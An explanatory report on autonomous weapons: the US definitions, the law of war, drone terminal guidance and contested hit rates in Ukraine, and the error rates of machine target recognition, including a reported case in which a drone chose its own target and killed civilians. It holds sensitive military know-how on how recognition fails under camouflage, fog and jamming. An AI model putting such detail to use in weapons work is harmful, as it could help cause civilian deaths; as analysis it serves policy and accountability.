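# Autonomous weapons in complex combat: where they help operators and where human judgement is needed

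## How an attack is carried out and where autonomy enters

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack a target with no further action by an operator. It need not look like a robot or contain artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys radar transmitters, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security. A far more sophisticated drone that finds its own way to the front, tracks a tank with its camera and steers itself into it falls outside the definition if a person chose the tank.

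Governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Supporters expect autonomy to make attacks more accurate and spare civilians, while critics expect it to take life-and-death decisions away from the people who should answer for them. But "autonomy" covers everything from a homing missile to a machine that finds and attacks targets on its own, which makes it hard to tell whether the two sides contradict each other. This section therefore begins with what happens in an attack.

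### The six steps

When a target turns up during operations, rather than being listed by planners days earlier, American forces divide the attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" something is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The "target" step covers deciding to attack and choosing the weapon. The U.S. Army's targeting manual describes the sequence in an appendix, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use the same terms in the latest public edition of their targeting doctrine. Soldiers call the sequence the "kill chain", a term also used in The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial guide to doctrine.

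Take the small first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by the picture from its camera and crashes into the target. One such strike in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. There is a pilot for each drone in the package, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the call to engage. The engineer's work comes before the attack. The rest divides roughly like this:

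| Step | What someone has to settle | Who settles it in the crew | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Is anything out there? | The operator at the sensor feeds | Pick objects out of hours of video |
| Fix | What is it, and where exactly? | The same operator, with the commander | Sort the object into a class, such as tank or truck |
| Track | Where is it now? | The pilot of a reconnaissance drone | Hold the object in view as it moves |
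| Target | Should this be attacked, now, with this weapon? | The commander | Propose a target, or apply criteria that people set beforehand |
| Engage | How does the drone get there? | The pilot of the strike drone | Steer the last stretch after the radio link fails |
| Assess | What did it hit? | Whoever still has a camera on the spot | Compare pictures from before and after |

Most of these questions have answers that someone could check, such as whether there is a tank behind the barn. Whether to attack the tank is a different sort of question, because a commander who knows all the facts can still get it wrong.

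Ukrainian units already leave parts of the other steps to software, and CSIS describes their use of automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal and could identify and rank targets with onboard vision.

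Public sources disagree on whether any drone in use can carry out every step of an attack by itself. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters before it strikes, as autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS states in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Sources also disagree about the Turkish Kargu-2. A 2021 United Nations report discussed its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes. Even a captured drone might not settle such a case, because the answer depends on the mode in which its crew launched it.

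### Three classes of weapon

The official American definitions are based on the decision in the fourth step. They come from *DoD Directive 3000.09*, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons that took effect in January 2023.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Software may do all the other work, which includes acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

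Academics and journalists more often speak of a human in, on or out of "the loop". Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which cannot attack until a person acts, and "on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons, whose attacks a person can stop but need not approve. "Out of the loop" commonly refers to autonomous weapons that no operator is in a position to stop.

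The United States does not require a human in the loop, though readers often assume it does. Before the 2023 revision of the Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase appeared nowhere in it. The revised directive also omits the phrase and calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has since appeared in military doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance, which is unreleased but was read by Bloomberg reporters. According to their article, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, the guidance describes "human in the loop" systems as current practice and envisages later ones in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official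 told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Much depends on what the directive means by "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one. But if an operator sends a weapon to find and destroy any tank of a given model, the operator has not selected the targets in the directive's sense, and the weapon is acting autonomously. Just Security describes a case in between. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, the directive doesn't make clear whether an operator selected those tanks. When the revised directive came out, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it still left key terms ambiguous.

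The directive's wording may have changed since. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until early September, to update it. It is unconfirmed whether a new text is in force.

A weapon's class can also depend on how its crew uses it. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call to engage or abort, which puts that person in the loop. The Department of Defense counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, although the missile's own sensor finds the target in flight, because crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is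 where the sensor will look when it switches on. The crew does select the target, but that selection depends on their having correctly predicted what will be in the sensor's view.

Some of the relevant software sits outside the weapon. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject, and does not fire. Under the directive's definitions, a weapon that attacks only what an officer has accepted from such a list is semi-autonomous, however briefly the officer reviewed the proposal. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any command software that can itself select and engage targets, because it expects lethal decisions to be made increasingly in such software. The wider definition would cover software that acts without an operator, but not systems in which an officer approves proposals too quickly.

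### What the law asks, and what combat does to it

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, places three duties on an attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon or a different angle, waiting for a street to empty, or calling off the attack.

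Some of these duties span more than one of the six steps. Distinction starts with identification but requires more than correct classification, since a truck that software has classified correctly may be carrying shells or civilians. Proportionality is part of the decision to attack. Precautions apply from the first sighting until the weapon can no longer be diverted, which matters when the crew loses contact with it partway through the attack.

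Combat makes these steps harder, and different conditions affect different steps. Most of today's drones need a continuous link to a human operator, and CSIS notes that most of them drop out of the sky or drift off course when terrain, distance or electronic warfare such as jamming cuts it. Concealment makes targets harder to find and fix. In its working paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), the United States conceded that commanders may misidentify civilians in good faith, particularly when fighting armed groups that hide among the population. The decision to attack is harder when civilians are nearby, because it must account for possible harm to them. Fatigue makes it harder for people to keep watching.

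The number of weapons and the speed of combat also matter. Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's count, or around 170 a day. On a smaller scale, troops under fire have to react at once, and the United States acknowledged in the same paper that this leaves less time for precautions.

Software could help with some of these problems, but it can fail too. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) and unanticipated battlefield situations among the things that can make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons fail. Much of what defeats a human operator can also defeat the machine, though not always in the same way or at the same time.

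### Two claims that can both be true

The United States put the supporters' case in humanitarian terms. "Smart" weapons that use computers and autonomous functions to apply force more precisely, it argued, have already reduced the risk to civilians, and states should encourage the technology rather than stigmatise it. It listed five ways in which autonomy could help:

1. Weapons can destroy or disarm themselves, so that a shell that misses or a mine that has served its purpose does not kill someone later.
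2. Software can sift surveillance data and make commanders more aware of civilians, hospitals and other protected places.
3. Planners can estimate the effects of a strike faster and more accurately.
4. Weapons that automatically identify, track, select and engage targets can hit more accurately, with fewer shots and smaller warheads.
5. Soldiers need to shoot back in haste less often, when robots scout ahead, sensors locate the source of enemy fire, and automatic defences stop incoming rounds.

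The first three leave the choice of target to people, as does most of the fifth, except for the automatic defences that engage incoming rockets and shells. Only the fourth clearly includes target selection by software, and the evidence for it is mixed. The best-known case in the paper is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which withstood hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs brought it down. The Department of Defense treats laser-guided munitions as manually guided and excludes them from its directive on autonomy, so the bridge is good evidence for precision but not for letting software choose targets. Several of the other examples were still in development in 2018, and the paper gives no figures for civilian lives saved.

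Critics' concerns begin with the moment a weapon is activated. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in upholding the law of war, warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, making it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians. Anews explains that the person operating the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The United Nations human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, objects that such weapons select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and foresees unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability.

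The worry about prediction is most serious for proportionality. Someone who does not know where a strike will land can at best weigh the lives of whoever is likely to be in the area, rather than those of the people actually at that spot.

Whether the supporters or the critics are right depends on how the drone is used. In one case, the drone crew's commander looks at a tank in a field, judges that no civilians are close, and orders the strike. Jamming cuts the link for the last few hundred metres, and terminal guidance steers the drone into the tank rather than the farmhouse beyond it. The supporters are right about this strike, and the critics' complaint hardly applies, because a person chose the target, the place and very nearly the time. The critics are right if the commander instead sends the same drone, with the same camera and much the same software, to search ten square kilometres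 for anything that looks like a tank. Used this way, the drone may be more accurate once it has found something, but that accuracy is no substitute for judging what is beside the target when the drone arrives.

The claims are therefore often, but not always, about different steps. One of the United States' examples is the CBU-105, a bomb that scatters smaller munitions whose sensors seek out tanks and armoured vehicles. The crew decides where to drop it, and the sensors determine which vehicles to hit. Here the two sides disagree about the same step, and much depends on what the weapon is compared with. The United States compared it with munitions that scatter unguided, and against those it looks clearly safer for people living nearby. A critic would compare it with a person choosing each vehicle, but the paper does not make that comparison. For each function that software can take over in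 an attack, including guidance, recognition and rapid defence, it therefore helps to ask what improves, compared with what, and who still makes which judgements.

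## Guidance after a person has chosen the target

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last part of its flight to a target that someone has already chosen. On the small attack drones used in the war in Ukraine, it only finishes a dive that the pilot began and may no longer control. Ukrainian soldiers call this "last-mile" navigation, though the distance is usually shorter than a mile. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar puts it at 100 to 1,000 metres in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

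### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand. When a target comes into view, the pilot marks it on the screen and hands control to the software. One program then finds the marked object in each new picture, and another flies the drone towards it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* likens the tracking to the autofocus that decent cameras have had for years. In its simplest form, the software only finds the same patch of picture again, without identifying the object as a tank.

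A drone that has locked onto its target keeps going despite problems that can make a hand-flown drone fail in the last kilometre. Pilots see the camera picture two to three seconds late, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, March 2025). A drone flying at 100 km/h covers roughly 55 to 85 metres in that time, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Terrain, jamming or the drone's own movement can also cut the radio link. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, told Business Insider about a mid-range drone that can lose its satellite connection when it dives steeply, as reported in Dnes.bg's Bulgarian article *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

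The lock can fail. Simple software follows a cluster of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow or behind a line of trees, because the pixels change. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that its newer software recognises the vehicle as an object and so can keep tracking it through shadow. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said he found the software most useful when the target was already on fire. He said trees confused it and it could mistake a puddle with a metallic glint for a vehicle.

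A drone that loses its lock may miss, or it may steer into something else. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. Hitting the debris was harmless, but the same error could cause harm if the drone hit something else.

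### Where the hit rates come from

Bondar reports that hand-flown drones succeed about 10 to 20 percent of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation about 70 to 80 percent. Crews using autonomous navigation often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and a soldier can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. She describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but by her own figures only crews that start near 20 percent would see a gain that small. Going from 10 to 80 percent would be an eightfold gain.

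The figures come from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies told Bondar that they were correct, which gives them some support, but some of those companies sell the product, and people in a small industry repeat each other's numbers. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing is behind much of the talk about AI drones. She published no sortie records and no trial in which the same crews flew with and without the software against similar targets. She also gave no count of guided drones that hit something other than what the pilot had marked, the number that matters most for civilians.

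The comparison also depends heavily on who is flying. According to Bondar's interviewees, highly skilled pilots already achieve hit rates of 30 to 50 percent by hand, so the software would multiply their hits by between 1.4 and 2.7. Most of the benefit goes to soldiers who fly badly, or who are tired or frightened. A hit also does not always destroy the target, because drones with a lock arrive within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius" and may not strike a tank where its armour is thin. This may be how guided drones can hit more often yet still be "often less precise than a skilled human pilot", according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

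It's also unclear whether the percentages are measured from the same starting point. A hand-flown mission counts as a failure even if the drone goes down before any target is in sight, whereas terminal guidance starts only once the pilot has found a target. If the 70 to 80 percent refers only to drones that got that far, it is not comparable with the 10 to 20 percent. If, for illustration, half of all drones never reached a target to lock on to, a 75 percent success rate after the lock would come to about 38 percent of launches, no better than a good pilot. A Ukrainian developer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War gave some reason for this concern in May 2025, when he said crews struggled to get small drones with machine vision within range of a target at all.

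The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, gives a figure close to Bondar's. He told the Kyiv Independent that his company's product had raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent in preliminary results from one brigade. Azhnyuk's company sells the product, and he was one of the people Bondar interviewed, so his figure does not independently confirm Bondar's.

Others were much less impressed at the time. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting daily, concluded in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale. The same developer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press much the same after his unit tried it. Many units preferred drones controlled through a trailing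 fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt.

The results Bondar's interviewees described may have come from good products used by well-supported crews, while the average soldier got worse results. Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, out of nearly two million. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone software firm Twist Robotics, says they were first used on a large scale in March 2024, but interest had collapsed by June because another company had sold large numbers of cheap kits without offering training. The kits worked badly, partly because soldiers set them up wrongly, so half an hour of instruction is evidently not enough for every system.

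### What a higher hit rate changes

The hit rates are uncertain, but they allow a rough estimate of how many drones a crew would need. If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, and the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90 percent chance of a hit | Misses per hit |
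|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent (by hand) | 6.7 | 15 | 5.7 |
| 40 percent (skilled pilot, by hand) | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 75 percent (with terminal guidance) | 1.3 | 2 | 0.3 |

A drone fitted with The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $448, according to the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. At a 75 percent hit rate, that works out to about $600 per hit. A hand-flown drone with a 15 percent hit rate would have to cost less than $90 to match that cost per hit.

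The last column matters for civilians because every miss is a warhead that comes down somewhere, and guidance at these rates would cut the misses per hit by a factor of 17. Each guided miss may be more dangerous, however, because a drone with a bad lock flies at whatever it has locked on to, whereas a hand-flown drone that loses its link usually falls in open country. Guided drones would still do less stray harm per hit unless each of their misses was at least 17 times as dangerous as a hand-flown drone's. That seems unlikely, though nobody has published the counts that would settle it. An army may also attack more often if each hit costs less.

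Assuming that shots are independent overstates the benefit of sending more drones with either method. If fog or dense trees defeat every lock on one day in five, and drones hit 94 percent of the time on the other four, the average is still 75 percent. But a second drone then raises the chance of a hit only to 80 percent, and sending more that day cannot raise it further. A jammer that covers the whole approach has a similar effect on drones that pilots fly by hand.

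### The evidence from 2026

The institute's judgement that AI drones were not in use at scale no longer holds for Ukraine. The American military journalist David Axe reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that large numbers of short-range drones began to receive terminal guidance during 2025. He says fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front followed in the spring of 2026. In August, Zhluktenko, who used to fly drones, said that many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock and called it "quite useful".

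Seven companies took part in the first large common test in September, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Brave1 is the state's defence technology cluster). Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. This is real progress, because in May 2025 the developer quoted above had said that the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

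The result is weaker evidence about the hit rate. A product that hits 75 percent of the time has an 84 percent chance of passing such a test, so about six passes out of seven is what to expect if Bondar's figure is right. But it would also be unsurprising if the hit rate were 65 or 90 percent. The ministry did not report the number of hits or test hand-flown drones for comparison, and its description of the scenario does not mention jamming or other vehicles that the software could have confused with the target.

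The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. Using ten times as many guided drones would produce the same increase even if the software had not improved, so the figure is better evidence of scale than of better guidance. Other counts also point to wide use. The ministry told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua that the armed forces use more than 70 AI systems for striking targets and that over 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones (*У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі*, 2026). The share of all Ukrainian drones that now have guidance is not public, but Bondar had estimated that Ukraine wanted half of those it bought in 2025 to have it.

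Russia also uses machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War says Russia first used it on the Lancet in the second half of 2023. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies itself to a target picked by an operator. Russia was quicker to field fibre-optic drones in bulk, and for a time these served it better. No hit rates comparable to the Ukrainian ones have appeared for Russian guided drones.

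### Calling off the attack

In all the Ukrainian cases so far, a person chose the target. The remaining worry is that the situation can change between the lock, when the pilot decides, and the drone's arrival. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to fly a kilometre and under four to fly 100 metres. In 36 seconds a civilian can walk 50 metres, far enough to come out of a house and reach a targeted vehicle, and a soldier can put up his hands. Soldiers do surrender to drones. Bondar's report opens with a Russian prisoner who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up.

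While the radio link lasts, the pilot can see a civilian in the drone's path and may be able to respond. How much the pilot can do depends on the system. Bondar writes in general terms that operators can override the autonomous functions, but she reports that the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, allows only small corrections to the drone's path after it locks onto the target. Whether a small correction is enough to miss a person depends on how early the pilot makes it. Once the link is lost, the pilot can neither see the civilian nor stop the drone.

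Defenders of the technology can answer that nobody can recall an artillery shell or many kinds of missile either. A shell fired at long range may be in the air for a minute, and the gunners often never see where it lands. A pilot who marks a tank on a live picture half a minute before impact decides later and with better information. This answer seems right for a parked tank in open country.

The pilot has less control over where a drone strikes when the target is moving. Unlike a shell, which lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, a drone locked on to a target follows that target. If the pilot marks a truck one kilometre ahead that is driving away at 50 km/h, a drone flying at 100 km/h needs 72 seconds to catch it. By then the truck is a kilometre further on, perhaps in a village. Homing missiles also follow their targets, but they cost far more and armies fire far fewer of them.

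A drone with terminal guidance can also be compared with other drones, not just with a shell. Before terminal guidance, losing the link generally meant losing the drone, which was bad for the crew but ended the attack. With guidance, many of those drones complete their strikes, and nobody can call them off. A fibre-optic drone also gets through jamming, and its pilot keeps the video feed and the controls until impact. Its cable limits its range, so it cannot replace guidance everywhere, but where it can reach, jamming alone is a poor reason to give up the ability to abort.

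Developers are also lengthening the interval between a person's choice of target and the strike. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every side and a cheap attack drone used the pictures to find it again. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators deliberately did not intervene, and the drone corrected itself. This method could extend autonomous guidance from the "last mile" to a hundred kilometres or more. A person would still have chosen the car, but if the drone flew 100 km at 100 km/h, the person's knowledge of the car's surroundings would be an hour old when it arrived.

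### When the drone chooses for itself

A drone that loses contact with its pilot and sight of its target can give up, look for the same vehicle again, or look for anything that resembles a target. If it does the last of these, it becomes an autonomous weapon system mid-flight. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 survey of the field by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned about this. He expected operators to guide a drone to the target area first and let it search only there, because one that had flown 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

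Ukraine's official position is that a person still makes the decision to strike, but practice may differ. According to Newser, some makers admitted to the New York Times that their systems can already attack soldiers without human input, though this does not show that crews use them that way.

Russia has gone further with its V2U drone, although the drone's autonomy was still in some doubt in 2025. Ukrainian engineers examined intercepted V2Us and found no parts through which an operator could control them. From this evidence and the drones' behaviour in combat, Bondar (2026) concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon and keeps using it despite civilian casualties.

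The best-documented case occurred in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* relays the findings of a New York Times investigation. Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front, with no radio link back to them. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people sheltering nearby.

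Both the choice of target and the guidance went wrong in that attack. If an operator had marked the propane tanks and the weapon had then missed by the same distance, the same three people would probably have died. An operator with a live picture could have noticed people close by and held back. But Russia's operators had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, so it is far from certain that they would have done so.

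By December such attacks had apparently reached Kyiv. Ukrainian jamming over the capital blocks both satellite navigation and radio control, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises the Ukrainian president. UA.News' *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system* reports him as saying that the drones continue on "autonomous guidance", which could mean only that they navigate to a fixed address. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports a much more serious claim from him, that the drones select targets with on-board systems. The Financial Times gave more detail, which a Ukrainian site reprinted as *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026). Beskrestnov explained that under jamming, a drone with the standard program keeps looking for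 a target until it runs out of fuel, while one with a different program strikes anywhere. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, agrees that Russia is using AI-equipped drones against both cities but adds that their target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). None of these accounts establishes which of the week's deadly strikes on Kyiv came from a drone that had chosen its own target.

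Someone on the ground would find it very hard to tell whether a person or the drone's software had chosen the target, because the hardware can be the same in both cases. Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia attack because the Russians had left the software on the drones' computers unencrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, so the wreck of a Ukrainian drone would give an investigator much less evidence.

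## Recognising targets by machine

A drone can choose its own target only if its software can tell targets from everything else in the picture. Target recognition software does this by finding objects in sensor data and sorting them into classes such as tank or truck. Many systems use it only to draw a box around an object on an operator's screen. Whether a person or a weapon then acts on the box, the software can miss a target or raise a false alarm by labelling something else as a target.

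### From labelled pictures to an alert

Developers train recognition software on pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and noted what it is. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) shows how much labour this can involve. Its collection contains 119 drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, with 58,897 boxes in three classes: heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured military vehicles, and trucks. The researchers built it to test tracking software, but developers label training pictures in much the same way.

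The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program runs a picture through the model, compares the result with the human label, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The model comes to rely on whatever patterns separated the classes in the training pictures, not on a rule someone wrote saying that tanks have tracks and a turret. Those patterns may include the turret, but also the mud that tanks tend to stand in.

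The model attaches a class and a score, usually between 0 and 1, to each object it finds. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the label is right nine times out of ten, even though the score looks like a probability. Someone has to choose the score above which an object counts as a target. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used a detector to mark military vehicles in pictures, kept every box that scored above 0.35, and then corrected the detector's mistakes by eye.

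Lowering the threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms. Finding more targets with fewer false alarms requires a better model or a better picture. A low threshold made sense for Stein and colleagues, who had time to check each box, and it may suit an analyst searching hours of video. If a weapon attacks whatever scores above the threshold, every false alarm is a possible attack on the wrong object, so there is a strong case for a high threshold, even though more targets will escape. An engineer may choose the threshold months before anyone launches the weapon.

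### Why "95 percent accurate" says little

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare targets are. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, 20 of them military. If its software finds 95 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980, it produces 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Only about 28 percent of its alerts are correct.

In general, if a share *s* of all objects is military, and the software flags a share *d* of the military objects and a share *f* of the others, then

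share of alerts that are right = *sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

| Illustrative software | Military objects found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95 percent, wrongly flags 5 percent | 19 | 49 | 28 percent |
| The same model with a higher threshold: finds 80 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent | 16 | 10 | 62 percent |
| A better model: finds 95 percent, wrongly flags 1 percent | 19 | 10 | 66 percent |

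Finding more targets barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. If software found all 20 military objects but still flagged 5 percent of the others, 29 percent of its alerts would be correct. Almost all of the improvement has to come from reducing false alarms, and even the better model in the table is wrong in a third of its alerts.

The model in the first row also labels 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, which makes it 95 percent accurate in the usual sense. A model that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate. If half the objects were military, as they might be in a set of test pictures, 95 percent of the first model's alerts would be right. A buyer therefore needs to know the share of targets found, the share of other objects wrongly flagged, and roughly how common targets will be where the army uses the model. Early publicity for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme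 for analysing drone footage with AI, gave much less information. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with "about 80 percent" accuracy a week into its combat trials.

A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. If so, software with the same error rates would confirm about 18 of the 19 military objects among the example's 68 alerts and only two or three of the 49 others, so 88 percent of the remaining alerts would be correct. But a tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle in one video frame usually resembles one in the next frame too. The error is more likely to be found from a different angle, with a different kind of sensor or by a person.

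### What researchers have measured

Armies seldom publish test results, so most of the usable numbers come from academic and government laboratories. These numbers are generally worse than the 95 percent in the example.

In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 1,700 drone pictures of military scenes. They report precision, the share of alerts that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. On black-and-white versions of the pictures, precision was 73 percent and recall was 67 percent. On versions with light artificial fog and blur, precision was 62 percent and recall was 56 percent. For every 100 real objects in the foggy versions, the model found about 56 and raised about 33 false alarms.

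An army might achieve better results than these, since each version of the model trained for only about an hour. In other respects, the results may overstate how well the software would work in the field. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition, so the fog results come from a model that had trained on foggy images. Their "thermal" pictures are recoloured daylight photographs, which contain no information about engine heat. The pictures also show military scenes, so military objects are far more common in them than along an ordinary road.

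Results on real combat footage are more uneven. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose image model on 289 vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had to sort them by function, such as armoured personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, a spread the paper attributes to video quality. The model had no special training on military vehicles, and a specialised one might have done better. But the task was also easier than a drone's, because the model did not have to find the vehicles first. The videos are on YouTube, so the model may also have trained on some of the same images.

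Software that works well one day can be wrong more often than right the next. This is what a commander most needs to know, and an average over the three videos would hide it.

Camouflage causes a similar drop. Stein and colleagues, most of them also at TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects missed objects, false alarms, wrong classes and badly placed boxes, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. The detector scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage covers. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. Confusing types is a serious error when they include the Russian T-90 and the German Leopard 2,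 which may be on opposite sides.

Retraining recovered part of the loss. The researchers used an image generator to paint camouflage onto their training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without any real drop on the others. Even pasting black bars over the pictures raised it to 62.6, because this trained the detector on partly hidden vehicles. However, the remedy depended on knowing the type of camouflage. The generator could paint convincing branches and nets but not the specialised covers, and the detector improved on those only after the researchers tuned the generator on 14 real examples.

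Evidence on how weather affects recognition is surprisingly limited. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports that rain, fog and snow reduce contrast and degrade both older and newer detection methods. In the related field of spotting drones from the ground, *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) notes that researchers recorded the standard Anti-UAV300 test videos only in clear air, so a high score on them does not show how well a detector works in fog. Alblas and colleagues list smoke among the conditions that can degrade recognition, but they did not measure its effect, and good public figures for smoke are hard to find.

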